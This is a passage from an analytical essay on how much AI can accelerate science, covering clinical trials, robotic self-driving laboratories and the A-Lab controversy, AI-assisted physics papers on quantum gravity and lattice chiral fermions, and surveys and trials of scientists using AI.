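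CRISPR is only a partial example of a discovery that more intelligence could have sped up. Some of the 25 years between the discovery of its repeated DNA sequences and its use in gene editing were lost to missed opportunities, but others were spent waiting for measurements that thinking could not replace. In 2005, biologists realised that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which led them to its function. They could see the match because other people had sequenced enough viruses to compare. A genius in 1990 would have lacked that data.

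### Can better ideas shorten a trial?

Amodei blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. He says a trial can quickly show that a drug works if it works very well, and cites the Covid vaccines as an example. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and Americans began receiving it that December. In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial of about 43,000 people, 162 people in the placebo group caught Covid, compared with 8 in the vaccine group, so the benefit was clear without years of testing. The pandemic also sped up the work, because infections came quickly, governments paid in advance and regulators reviewed data as it arrived.

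The statistics of trials partly support him. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, a trial comparing two averages needs about

n = 16σ²/Δ²

patients in each group, where Δ is the difference the drug makes and σ measures how much patients vary. A drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many patients. Suppose a trial needs 1,200 patients, recruits 100 a month and follows each for a year. It takes 24 months. If the drug worked twice as well, the trial would need 300 patients and take 15 months, which is only 1.6 times as fast because the year of follow-up stays.

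But much of the usual delay isn't biological. Patients in rentosertib's Phase 2 trial took the drug for 12 weeks, but almost three and a half years passed between the start of that trial and the first dose in Phase 3. Recruiting patients, analysing data, raising money and getting permission took up most of the remaining time. Fortune (2026) reports that the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute already use Claude-based agents to reduce similar delays in basic research, such as those caused by analysis and coordination.

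If everything except the biology took no time, a drug like this would take about two years: perhaps nine months for animal tests and Phase 1, twelve weeks for Phase 2 and a year for Phase 3. That would be nearly seven times as fast as Paul's 13.5 years, but it would require perfect organisation, with every patient ready on the first day.

Researchers can sometimes avoid a long wait by measuring something that changes sooner, such as the amount of HIV in a patient's blood. But a substitute that seems reasonable can mislead them badly. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. When researchers ran a proper trial, they found that two of the drugs suppressed the irregular beats but more than doubled the death rate. Amodei hopes for a measure of ageing that would let scientists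 test life-extending drugs quickly. Researchers would still have to check that the measure predicts how long people live, which could take decades for a new kind of drug.

Better ideas could help more by reducing the number of failures. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024), Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics linked their target to the disease. Knowing more about a target in advance evidently helps. If every drug that entered trials succeeded, the same number of trials would produce 9 to 13 times as many medicines, depending on whether we use Paul's success rates or BIO's. No AI will get every choice right, but reducing failures is the best route to a tenfold increase in new medicines, and it would work even if trials got no shorter.

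AI can also suggest new uses for existing drugs, which have already passed many safety tests. Thakur (*When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, 2026) describes two systems that do this. Google's Co-Scientist proposed treatments for a blood cancer, and a system called Robin suggested ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, for a common cause of sight loss. Both sets of results come from cells in a laboratory, so the drugs would still need trials in patients with those diseases. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (*The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, 2025) warn that large numbers of AI hypotheses could even hinder science without reliable ways to check them. Few patients with a rare disease are available and willing to join trials, so a hundred plausible drugs for it might be little more useful than five.

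The time drugs take to develop also counts against Amodei's forecast. Suppose AI began to find perfect molecules instantly in 2030, but the later stages still took as long as in Paul's figures. The first of those drugs would reach patients in 2039, and any invented after 2031 would arrive after the decade ended. Biologists might well learn a century's worth in those ten years, but patients would get a century of medicine in that time only if companies and regulators also made trials several times as fast.

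## Laboratories run by AI and robots

AI can propose new materials and drugs much faster than people can test them. In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a database of about 15 million calculations on crystals and asked it for a material that nobody had tried in a solar cell. In under five minutes, it picked a compound and planned how to make it. But checking such a plan requires a laboratory and often takes weeks, though robots might shorten that time.

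### How a self-driving laboratory works

A self-driving laboratory runs experiments in a cycle with little human help. Software picks an experiment and turns it into instructions for robots, which carry it out. Instruments measure the result, and the software uses the measurement to pick the next experiment. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a system called Eve established this design for drug discovery, and later laboratories have applied it to catalysts, proteins and new materials.

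Many of these laboratories pick experiments by Bayesian optimisation. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far, then uses it to predict how good the result of each untried recipe will be and to estimate how uncertain that prediction is. It then picks a recipe that looks promising, or one whose result is so uncertain that trying it would be informative.

Choosing experiments well can save more time than running them faster. Suppose a recipe has four settings, such as temperature and heating time, and each can take ten values. That makes 10,000 recipes, and a laboratory that tests 21 a day would need 16 months to try them all. Robots twice as fast would still need eight months. In the comparisons that Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, software that chose the experiments typically reached its target with a sixth as many as the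 method it was compared with. The gain ranged from 1.3-fold to 100-fold and tended to be larger for recipes with more settings. The software's lead over random choice was usually greatest after 10 to 20 experiments per setting, or two to four days of testing in this example.

Most of these comparisons overstate the software's advantage, because they test it against picking experiments at random or working through a grid, which no good chemist would do. In one of the few comparisons with people, 50 expert chemists and an optimiser each tried to improve the yield of the same reaction. The chemists were ahead after five experiments because they could use their knowledge of chemistry, which the optimiser lacked. By the fifteenth experiment, the optimiser was ahead on average, and within 50 it found the best recipe, which none of the chemists did. In a much simpler test with only temperature to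 adjust, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the optimiser needed 10.

### Millions of crystals on paper

In November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that an AI system, GNoME, had found 2.2 million new crystals. A crystal is stable if its atoms can't release energy by rearranging into other compounds. GNoME predicted which crystals would be stable, and its developers checked the predictions with conventional physics calculations and used the results to train it further. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) called the discovery "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge" and singled out 380,000 of the crystals as the most stable.

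Dividing 2.2 million by the 2,800 new materials a year that earlier computer searches had helped to find gives about 800 years. So the 800 years describes how much faster people could predict crystals, not make them. Other researchers had independently made 736 of GNoME's crystals by then.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, the experienced materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. They picked ten of the most stable crystals at random, and each had essentially the same structure as a known compound. About 11 per cent of the entries contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium or plutonium, which makes them impractical for batteries. The chemists still thought the method was promising, but said it needed more input from people who specialise in making crystals.

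### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

On the same day, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) at Berkeley reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, could make such predicted materials. They gave it 58 compounds to make, most of which they believed nobody had made before. Software trained on published recipes suggested which powders to combine and how hot to heat them. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, baked them, ground up the product and put it in an X-ray machine. Other software identified the product from its X-ray pattern. If the target made up less than half of the product, the A-Lab tried another recipe.

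In 17 days the A-Lab tested 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and reportedly made 41 of its 58 target compounds. Most of the successes came from copying recipes for similar materials, and the software that learned from failures added only six.

Chemists soon objected. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) went through the products one by one and concluded that none was new. The main problem was disorder. When a crystal contained two similar metals, the computer predictions gave each metal its own fixed positions, but in a hot furnace the two often mix at random, and chemists had already made many of the mixed versions. Leeman and colleagues thought that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known mixed versions of the predicted compounds. The ordered and mixed versions can have nearly identical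 X-ray patterns, so the A-Lab's software could easily mistake one for the other.

The critics also argued that the A-Lab had looked for evidence that it had made its target, when it should also have tried to show that the product was a known material. One of them, Robert Palgrave of University College London, told Chemistry World (2024) that the X-ray analysis was at "completely novice human level".

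Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with more data. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what a laboratory could do on its own. About two years later, the team published an *Author Correction*, writing that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's software, "not necessarily new to science". They had also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of the compounds, found four inconclusive, and dropped one because it had been in the software's training data. Reviewers had checked the work.

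The A-Lab probably made most of what it set out to make, but it didn't discover dozens of materials in 17 days. It took about two years to establish what the robots had made in that time. Even at the corrected rate of about two compounds a day, one A-Lab would need nearly 500 years to make GNoME's 380,000 crystals.

AI has since become better at avoiding this kind of mistake. In the solar-cell search, Claude first chose a compound of strontium, tin and sulphur. It dropped the idea after calculating that making the compound would release very little energy, so the strontium and tin would probably mix at random in a hot furnace. The A-Lab's planners had overlooked this effect.

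Some newer systems also try to disprove their own hypotheses. Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, had AI agents grow thin films of a battery material. The agents tested both conditions they expected to work and conditions they expected to fail. After 18 experiments, the agents found that the best films grow only between 650 and 690 °C. They also wrote an account of how temperature affects the crystals, which people can check and use.

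### A hundred times as fast as a person?

Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. At the 2023 rate of 21 experiments a day, this would mean that a person completes only about one experiment every five days. A chemist can put eight samples in a furnace at once, so 100 seems too high as a measure of experiments completed. It may be more accurate for the whole cycle of planning, making, measuring and deciding what to try next.

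Laboratories run by AI and robots still need people to fix problems and choose what to investigate. When a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out, the A-Lab stops and messages a graduate student, who may be able to solve the problem remotely using the laboratory's cameras.

Ceder's group has published detailed timings for a newer version of the A-Lab, which works inside a sealed box of nitrogen because its materials react with air. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory*, Fei, Rendy and colleagues (2026) used it to look for solids that conduct lithium, which could replace the flammable liquid in batteries. Agents running on GPT-5 chose most of the recipes. The laboratory made and measured 352 samples in 53 days, or six to seven a day. People still had to seal the samples by hand for the X-ray machine and help with the electrical measurements.

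People designed the first 77 samples, and none met the team's standard for purity and conductivity. One of the agents' first 75 samples met it, and four of their last 75 did. Fei and colleagues describe this as a roughly fourfold improvement, but a rise from one success to four could easily be luck.

One of the best samples shows more clearly what the agents contributed. An early mixture of lithium, manganese, scandium and chlorine had conducted poorly. An agent noticed signs that the powders hadn't fully reacted and raised the temperature in steps from 450 °C to 550 °C. With a slightly different mixture, conductivity tripled. A good chemist would probably have tried the same thing, but might not have gone back to one disappointing sample among hundreds.

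### AI companies in the laboratory

OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. It aimed to make protein more cheaply in a mixture of cell parts rather than in living cells. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the cost fell by 40 per cent. According to R&D World, GPT-5 designed and analysed 36,000 experiments over six months and reduced the cost to $422 per gram.

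That is about 200 experiments a day, nearly ten times the A-Lab's rate. Robots can move small amounts of liquid much more easily than powders, and without living cells, nobody has to wait for growth. A 40 per cent saving in six months is useful, but the team measured it on one fluorescent protein commonly used in such tests, and the goal was a single number that GPT-5 could keep trying to improve. The result is little evidence of how well AI would run a laboratory whose goal was to find out how something works.

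Google has a prototype in which agents design molecules and test them with a liquid-handling robot. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes how the software keeps an up-to-date model of the bench, including how much liquid is in each container. The software checks every plan against this model so that the robot doesn't hit anything or draw up air. In one search, the system seemed to have found a better molecule, but control experiments showed that the molecule didn't really recognise its target. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google's scientists still review the designs, check the plans and watch the robot.

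### Delays that robots can't remove

In Ceder's nitrogen-filled laboratory, the robots spend about 76 minutes on each sample: 19 weighing powders, 20 mixing them, and 37 grinding the product and preparing it for the X-ray machine. Heating takes 21 hours on average. If the robots did their part instantly, a sample would be ready only 6 per cent sooner.

Robots help mainly by working at night and at weekends. A chemist who loads a furnace every weekday morning gets five batches a week. A robot that reloads it as soon as it is free gets eight, or 1.6 times as many. Robots also record every step, so nobody has to copy out results or work out later which powder went into which sample.

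Choosing better experiments multiplies this gain. If the software needs a sixth as many experiments, the whole search goes nearly ten times as fast. But that figure of a sixth comes mostly from comparisons with random choice. The experts in the temperature test needed only about 1.3 times as many trials as the optimiser, so the search would go only about twice as fast as theirs. The gain over good chemists is probably larger when there are many settings to adjust, though few people have measured it.

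A laboratory can also buy more furnaces, but this helps less when each experiment depends on the last. Twenty rounds of 21 hours take more than 17 days, however many furnaces there are. A robot also can't make a slow reaction fast. Reactions were too slow for 11 of the 17 compounds that the original A-Lab failed to make. Szymanski and colleagues later made two of these 11 by regrinding the samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures, which the A-Lab's software couldn't yet select.

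The slowest step may be building the laboratory. Most robotic laboratories can run only the procedures that engineers designed them for, and a new kind of experiment can require a lot of new engineering. Giving the robots instructions in plain words does not yet reliably solve this problem. R&D World reports that AutoLabs, a system that turns a chemist's description into robot commands, could fully carry out only two of five test experiments on the physical robot.

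In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues try to automate the engineering too. Their agents work out what a laboratory lacks for an experiment, write the software to control the equipment, and practise each movement in simulation before a robot tries it. In one test, the agents set up and ran an experiment that made tiny light-emitting crystals in 96 small wells. The experiment had 19 robotic stages and included eight hours at 60 °C. People set the goal and approved the plans.

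If this works widely, changing what a laboratory does could take days instead of months. But the agents combined existing equipment. When a question needs an instrument nobody has built, someone still has to design it, pay for it and make it.

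## Fundamental physics, where the aim is a new explanation

Even with robots that can run experiments overnight, nobody can run most of the experiments that would settle the deepest questions in physics. To test gravity directly at the scale where quantum effects should become strong, a particle accelerator would need about a million billion times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider. Physicists therefore have to judge many ideas about the basic laws of nature by argument alone. They want a new explanation of why the world behaves as it does, and such an explanation is also hard to score.

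### Altman's question to Deutsch

On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was in Berlin to collect an award from the publisher Axel Springer. According to Telecomlive's *Would that be enough to convince you*, his host connected him live to David Deutsch in Oxford, the physicist who wrote Altman's favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch said that real intelligence means creating knowledge, not repeating or remixing it.

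Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had worked out quantum gravity and "could tell you its story of how it did it", as Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes him. The story would include which problems the model had been thinking about and why it chose this one. Altman asked whether that would show that GPT-8 was an AGI, and Deutsch answered, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

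In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch reasons that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story. Human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations," he said, and doesn't mechanically turn them into actions the way a model turns a prompt into an output.

Deutsch also holds that no fixed test can certify an AGI, but solving quantum gravity isn't a fixed test in his sense, because nobody knows the correct answer in advance. He agreed only that passing would be enough to show that an AI is an AGI. Failing would prove little, since no human physicist has solved it either.

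The model's story of why it chose the problem is the weakest part of the test. A language model can write a convincing story even when a user assigned the problem, so someone would have to compare the story with a record of what the model did. Altman also named quantum gravity in advance, and it is one of the most famous open problems in science, so a model that now picks it hasn't shown much independence.

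### A proposed quantum theory of gravity

In general relativity, gravity is the curvature of space and time. Physicists have quantum theories of the other forces. The usual way to build one for gravity is to start with flat space, treat gravity as a small disturbance, and add corrections in powers of Newton's constant, G. This method eventually produces infinities that nobody can remove without adding an endless list of unknown constants.

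In late November 2026, Chandrasekaran proposed a way to avoid this in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*. He works both at Stanford and on OpenAI's reasoning team, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). He wrote the paper with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Chandrasekaran's theory describes a region called a causal diamond, which is defined by two events, one later than the other. It contains every place and moment you could visit on the way from the first to the second without travelling faster than light. Its edge consists of light rays spreading out from the first event and light rays closing in on the second, and the two sets meet at a sphere. He describes the gravitational field by what happens along these rays. Einstein's equations restrict which fields are possible, and along light rays those restrictions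 become simple enough to solve exactly. He solves them first, then turns what is left into a quantum theory.

He also avoids expanding in powers of G. In one calculation he gets a finite answer when G keeps its real value, although the expansion gives infinity. A simple integral shows how this can happen:

∫₁^∞ dx / (x(1 + gx)) = ln(1 + 1/g)

The answer is finite for any positive g, and for g = 0.01 it is about 4.6. But if you expand in powers of g before integrating, the first term is the integral of 1/x, which is infinite. In Chandrasekaran's theory, gravity keeps the answer finite by focusing light rays.

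He claims to recover several results that physicists already expect from a quantum theory of gravity:

- A black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area, as Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found in the 1970s.
- For large black holes, that formula needs a small correction, which Ashoke Sen had calculated by another method.
- At low energies, the theory turns into Einstein's equations with their first quantum corrections.

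He also argues that a diamond of limited size has only finitely many independent states. The theory covers gravity in empty space, without matter or other forces, so it would not be the "theory of everything" that some people on social media announced.

Chandrasekaran writes that he developed several of the calculations and proofs by going back and forth with Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens. atdotde's *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), a physics blog post that is mostly a conversation with Claude, relays a Brazilian news report on how he and Astra divided the work. Chandrasekaran says he chose the question, set the physical assumptions and judged the answers.

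Chan and colleagues equate 500,000 tokens with a day of a researcher's work. At that rate, Astra did about 800 days of work on the paper, or more than three working years. The true figure could be much lower, because a long collaboration uses many tokens on dead ends and rereading earlier work.

### How physicists responded

The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, called it the work of a serious physicist but said it "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity". He thinks the classical part, about light rays, is sound, and his main doubts are about the next step. In classical physics, position times momentum equals momentum times position, but in quantum theory the order matters. A classical theory doesn't determine which order to use, and different choices can give different quantum theories. Chandrasekaran himself lists as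 an open question whether the symmetries of general relativity would settle the choice.

Oppenheim suggests three checks for any candidate theory, and he thinks this one passes none of them:

1. It should give the right black hole entropy by counting microscopic states. Chandrasekaran gets the formula from an older kind of argument that doesn't count them.
2. It should have the symmetry of general relativity, in which the laws don't depend on how you label points in space and time. Chandrasekaran assumes this symmetry instead of showing that the theory has it.
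3. It should reduce to general relativity when quantum effects are small. Oppenheim says the argument for this uses a mathematical object that Chandrasekaran never constructs.

Oppenheim also had a swarm of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of theory. They found 21, and judged that the paper solves one minor one, sidesteps seven, gets past six by assumption and doesn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim has not checked all of this himself, and he has a rival theory, so his verdict alone shouldn't decide the matter.

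A more technical criticism came soon after, on 29 November, when Mogni (2026) argued in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* that Chandrasekaran's argument for finitely many states is missing two steps. The argument uses a "clock" that follows light along the edge of the diamond and reads higher when gravitational waves delay the light. Capping the reading is supposed to limit both the diamond's size and the radiation in it.

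One is a proof that some states stay under the cap. Quantum fields fluctuate more strongly over shorter distances. Mogni proves that, in a simplified version of the theory, these fluctuations push even the lowest possible reading past any cap as you include finer and finer detail. You could subtract the fluctuations, but in the version Mogni studied, infinitely many states then fit under the cap. Mogni leaves open whether the full theory escapes the problem.

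The other missing step is in counting the states. Mogni finds that a key quantity in the argument is finite only if the number of states is already finite, which is what Chandrasekaran set out to prove. Oppenheim independently makes a similar complaint, and their agreement on this gap is stronger evidence against the argument than either critic's general doubts.

Chandrasekaran posted a third version on 4 December. In it he writes that a fully rigorous proof that the clock works on every state in his construction "remains to be done". He also leaves for later what he calls an important test, calculating how two gravitons, the particles of gravity, scatter off each other.

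The paper therefore doesn't yet meet the first condition of Altman's test, and it wouldn't meet the others even if every gap were closed. Chandrasekaran chose the problem, so there is no story of why Astra chose it. A long record of how he and Astra worked presumably exists, but he has published only a sentence or so about it, and readers can't tell which of the central ideas came from the model. Some of the groundwork also predates the paper. Wieland had already built a quantum theory for a narrower class of fields on a light cone, and found that areas come in discrete steps, in *Quantum geometry of the null cone* (2024).

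Serious objections to the paper appeared within days. But Oppenheim points out that physics has nothing like Lean, so he expects many more false alarms. The atdotde blogger turned to Claude because "nobody has the actual time to read papers anymore". If AI can write a plausible 83-page theory much faster than experts can find the mistake in it, checking will limit the pace of progress, even if AI helps with both the writing and the checking.

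### The Standard Model on a grid

A second result, by Nathaniel Craig, looks more secure, partly because he attempted something narrower. Craig is a particle theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI. The Standard Model describes the known particles and every force except gravity. Physicists mostly calculate with it by treating the forces as small corrections, but this method fails for quantities like the mass of the proton. For the strong force, which holds the proton together, they can instead divide space and time into a grid and calculate on a computer.

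The weak force is hard to handle this way because it acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. On a grid with spacing a, a particle's momentum p enters the simplest equations as sin(pa)/a. This expression is zero at p = 0, which corresponds to the intended particle, and again at p = π/a, where the curve slopes the other way. The second zero acts as an unwanted partner of the opposite handedness. Rajamani Narayanan and Herbert Neuberger found a way to remove the partners, but for more than 25 years nobody could complete the method for the full Standard Model.

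Craig's *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (2026) gave a candidate solution in October, and he described the work on OpenAI's blog on 15 November. Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026) summarises his account. Craig had a strategy but couldn't prove that it worked in every case. Astra suggested how to carry a set of force fields onto finer and finer grids, showed that the comparisons between grids converge on a definite answer, and led the work on the detailed proof. Three experts in the field reviewed it and asked probing questions.

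Craig calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". It needs much more work before anyone can use it in realistic simulations. He is still thinking about whether it has reflection positivity, a property physicists use to ensure that a theory on a grid gives sensible quantum probabilities. The result also doesn't show how to define the theory in continuous space and time, though he thinks OpenAI's recent proof that Yang–Mills theory exists supplies the missing piece.

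This is a real advance on an old problem, and the division of labour resembles that in much of the year's mathematics. But Craig and Astra defined the Standard Model more exactly rather than replacing it with a new explanation of nature.

### A test set in 1911

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether an AI system trained only on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity, which Einstein finished in 1915.

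The year is well chosen, because most of what Einstein needed existed by then. Bernhard Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces in the 1850s. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and two years later he realised that someone in a closed, falling box can't feel gravity. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Yet in 1911 Einstein predicted only half the correct bending of starlight, and he needed four more years and several false starts to get the equations right.

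Examiners could mark the answer easily. A system that derived both the 43 arcseconds and the full bending of starlight, from equations it had found on its own, would have done what Einstein did. Examiners could also run the test many times.

A fair test would be hard to set up. Scanned copies of old books often come with modern introductions, and one page about curved spacetime could spoil the result. The examiners know the answer, so they might hint at it in their questions. There is also far less text from before 1911 than developers use to train today's best models, so a failure might only show that the system had too little training text to become competent at physics.

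Passing the test would also fall short of what Deutsch wants, because whoever asks the system for a better theory of gravity has chosen the problem for it. Einstein chose the problem himself, when few other physicists saw anything urgent to fix.

Epoch AI tried a small version of the same idea with a training method, a much easier target than general relativity. Neither of the models that hadn't seen the method came close to matching it.

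### Ideas that waited a century

In both tests, someone can recognise success when it comes. But in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, Patel and Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos as 3Blue1Brown, discuss an idea whose value nobody could recognise for decades.

By the sixteenth century, mathematicians had formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree, the ones containing x⁴. They then spent more than two hundred years looking for a fifth-degree formula. Around 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that the older formulas depended on symmetry. If the four solutions of a fourth-degree equation are a, b, c and d, there are 24 ways to rearrange them, but the expression ab + cd takes only three values: ab + cd, ac + bd and ad + bc. Those three values solve a third-degree equation, which people already knew how to handle. To do the same for the fifth degree, Lagrange needed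 an expression in five letters that takes only three or four values over all 120 rearrangements, but no such expression exists.

Lagrange proved no great theorem this way. About fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that there is no general formula for solving fifth-degree equations. Then Évariste Galois, still a teenager, saw that the symmetries deserved study in their own right. The French academy rejected his work, which was unclear and incomplete, and he died after a duel in 1832. Joseph Liouville took up his notes in the 1840s, and about twenty years later Camille Jordan turned them into something like modern group theory. In the 1960s Murray Gell-Mann used group theory to predict quarks.

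A reward for solved problems alone would have gone to Abel and not to Galois. This matters for AI because developers can most easily train models on tasks they can grade quickly and reliably. Patel says it took a hundred years to verify that group theory was a good idea. Sanderson suggests also rewarding models for finding small concepts that explain a lot, but he doesn't think that would be easy to measure.

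Some theories can't be tested when they are proposed. Copernicus argued in 1543 that the Earth orbits the Sun, but astronomers couldn't measure the resulting yearly shift in a star's position until 1838, because it was too small for earlier telescopes. Peter Higgs and others predicted a new particle in 1964, and physicists had to build the Large Hadron Collider before they found it in 2012. Faster thinking would have shortened these waits only by helping people build better instruments sooner.

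Group theory needed readers who would take an obscure manuscript seriously and work out its uses, but it didn't need a new instrument. AI could greatly speed up that kind of work, since thousands of copies could each spend the equivalent of a year on an idea that looks odd. But they would have to persist, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours.

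### Do today's models guess, or only recombine?

Sanderson distinguishes drawing a "lightning bolt" between two existing fields from building a new "mountain", a theory that nobody had before. He spoke before the Riemann proof, and thought AI was beginning to connect fields but that building new theories would need a different kind of skill. He also suggested that a language model might know every field and still miss the links between them, because it learns to produce likely continuations of a text and a link that nobody has drawn before is unlikely.

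In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn also found no major new component in hundreds of the models' submissions. In the physics results, human experts supplied the problem and at least the opening strategy. Oppenheim expects AI to transform his subject soon, but he writes only that it may "one day" come up with new approaches of its own.

But some models have clearly made guesses that turned out to be right. SuperDataScience's *AI Making Theoretical Physics Breakthroughs* describes a case from February 2026 about gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. GPT-5.2 Pro reduced an expression with 32 variables to a single line. Physicists then asked it to guess a formula for any number of gluons, and it answered within minutes. The formula passed the standard consistency checks, and a stronger OpenAI model proved it after about 12 hours. Popper judged a guess by whether it survives criticism,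 not by where it comes from, so by his standard this was a conjecture. It was a modest one, because the model was continuing a pattern in a problem that people had defined, using the simplest approximation to the theory.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as recombining ideas. Patel wonders whether many of the biggest breakthroughs are just connections between ideas, and gives general relativity as an example, since it joins Riemann's geometry to special relativity. That is true in hindsight, but knowing which ideas to join is hard. If physicists have 10,000 useful ideas, there are about 50 million possible pairs, and nearly all of them would produce nothing useful. A machine that usually picked a good pair would be doing most of what people mean by having an original idea.

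So the number of attempts a model needs would be useful evidence. If it tries a million combinations and a checker picks the winner, much of the success is due to the checker. This approach still works well in mathematics, where checking is quick. It would work badly in quantum gravity, where experts need days or months to assess each candidate. Companies could publish the number of attempts, but they rarely do.

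Another would be a concept from an AI model that other researchers use on problems the concept wasn't made for, as physicists did with group theory. That could take decades, although it might happen sooner if some of those researchers were AI systems.

The evidence closest to what Deutsch asked for would be a model finding a fault that physicists had overlooked in an accepted theory, without being told what to work on. Physicists would not need an accelerator to recognise the fault. Einstein began with such a fault in 1905, when he noticed that textbooks gave one explanation for the current in a coil when a magnet moves past it and another when the coil moves past the magnet, although the current is the same.

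## Working scientists and the spread of new methods

Most scientists spend their days analysing data, running experiments, writing papers and applying for funding, rather than looking for faults in the accepted laws of nature. The pace of science as a whole therefore depends on how much AI helps with this ordinary work and on how many people use it well.

### Seven hours a week

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) is a study by researchers at Google, Google DeepMind, MIT and several other universities. They classified about 15 million anonymous exchanges with Gemini, Google's AI model. They also compiled an inventory of 2,690 specialised scientific models, such as AlphaFold, and surveyed 637 working scientists in the United States and Britain.

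About 360,000 of the Gemini exchanges seemed to be directly about research, according to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), and about 42 per cent of those involved analysing or modelling data. A biologist might predict a protein's shape with a specialised model such as AlphaFold, then have Gemini write the code that processes the prediction. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that each kind of AI makes the other more useful.

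In the survey, 47 per cent of scientists said they used AI every day, and another 31 per cent used it every week. About three quarters said it saved them time, on average 6.9 hours a week. They put most of that time back into research, including more experiments and harder problems.

Many news reports gave seven hours a week as the average time saved across all scientists, but Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) makes clear that the figure covers only those who save time. A scientist who now does 45 hours of work in 38 is about 1.18 times as fast. If the other quarter of scientists save nothing, the average falls to about 1.13. To become ten times as fast, a scientist would have to do the same 45 hours of work in 4.5.

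Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them on checking its output. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, quotes Codreanu as saying that 89 per cent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already allow for this, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on checking gains only about five. Scientists in health and biology spend the largest share, because checking can mean running an experiment.

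About 41 per cent of scientists also said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. For 44 per cent, the main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the previous two years. Scientists most often named physical experiments and data collection as their main obstacle, but only 24 per cent did so, or 30 per cent in the physical sciences and engineering, so most apparently face a different one.

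A longer list of ideas is valuable if someone can pick out the best ones. In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Codreanu is optimistic that AI will help with this, but his team didn't measure how good the untested hypotheses were. If they were mediocre, the backlog would be mostly a nuisance rather than a reason to build more laboratories.

### What the survey can't tell us

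The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may attract people who already use a lot of AI. Two other surveys show how much this matters. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) surveyed scientists who had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, and 98 per cent of them expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. In a *Nature* poll of 1,907 scientists, reported by BizPac Review (2026), 23 per cent thought AI was currently having a positive effect on research and 31 per cent thought the effect was negative. The two surveys differed in both their questions and their respondents.

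Time savings are also hard to estimate from memory. In METR's first trial, even experienced programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A survey cannot establish what caused a change, either. A backlog may grow because AI suggests more ideas, or because the laboratory lost a technician.

Nobody can calculate how many discoveries come from the hours saved. More than 80 per cent of the scientists thought their output had risen over the past three years, but they were judging their own work, and output could mean papers that few people will need.

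### A randomised trial

A trial that gives AI to some researchers at random avoids several of these problems. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports one that started in March 2026. The participants were social scientists who work with numerical data and didn't yet regularly use coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 of them two months' free access to its agent, Claude Code. Another 560 served as the control group, according to Faisal's *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (2026).

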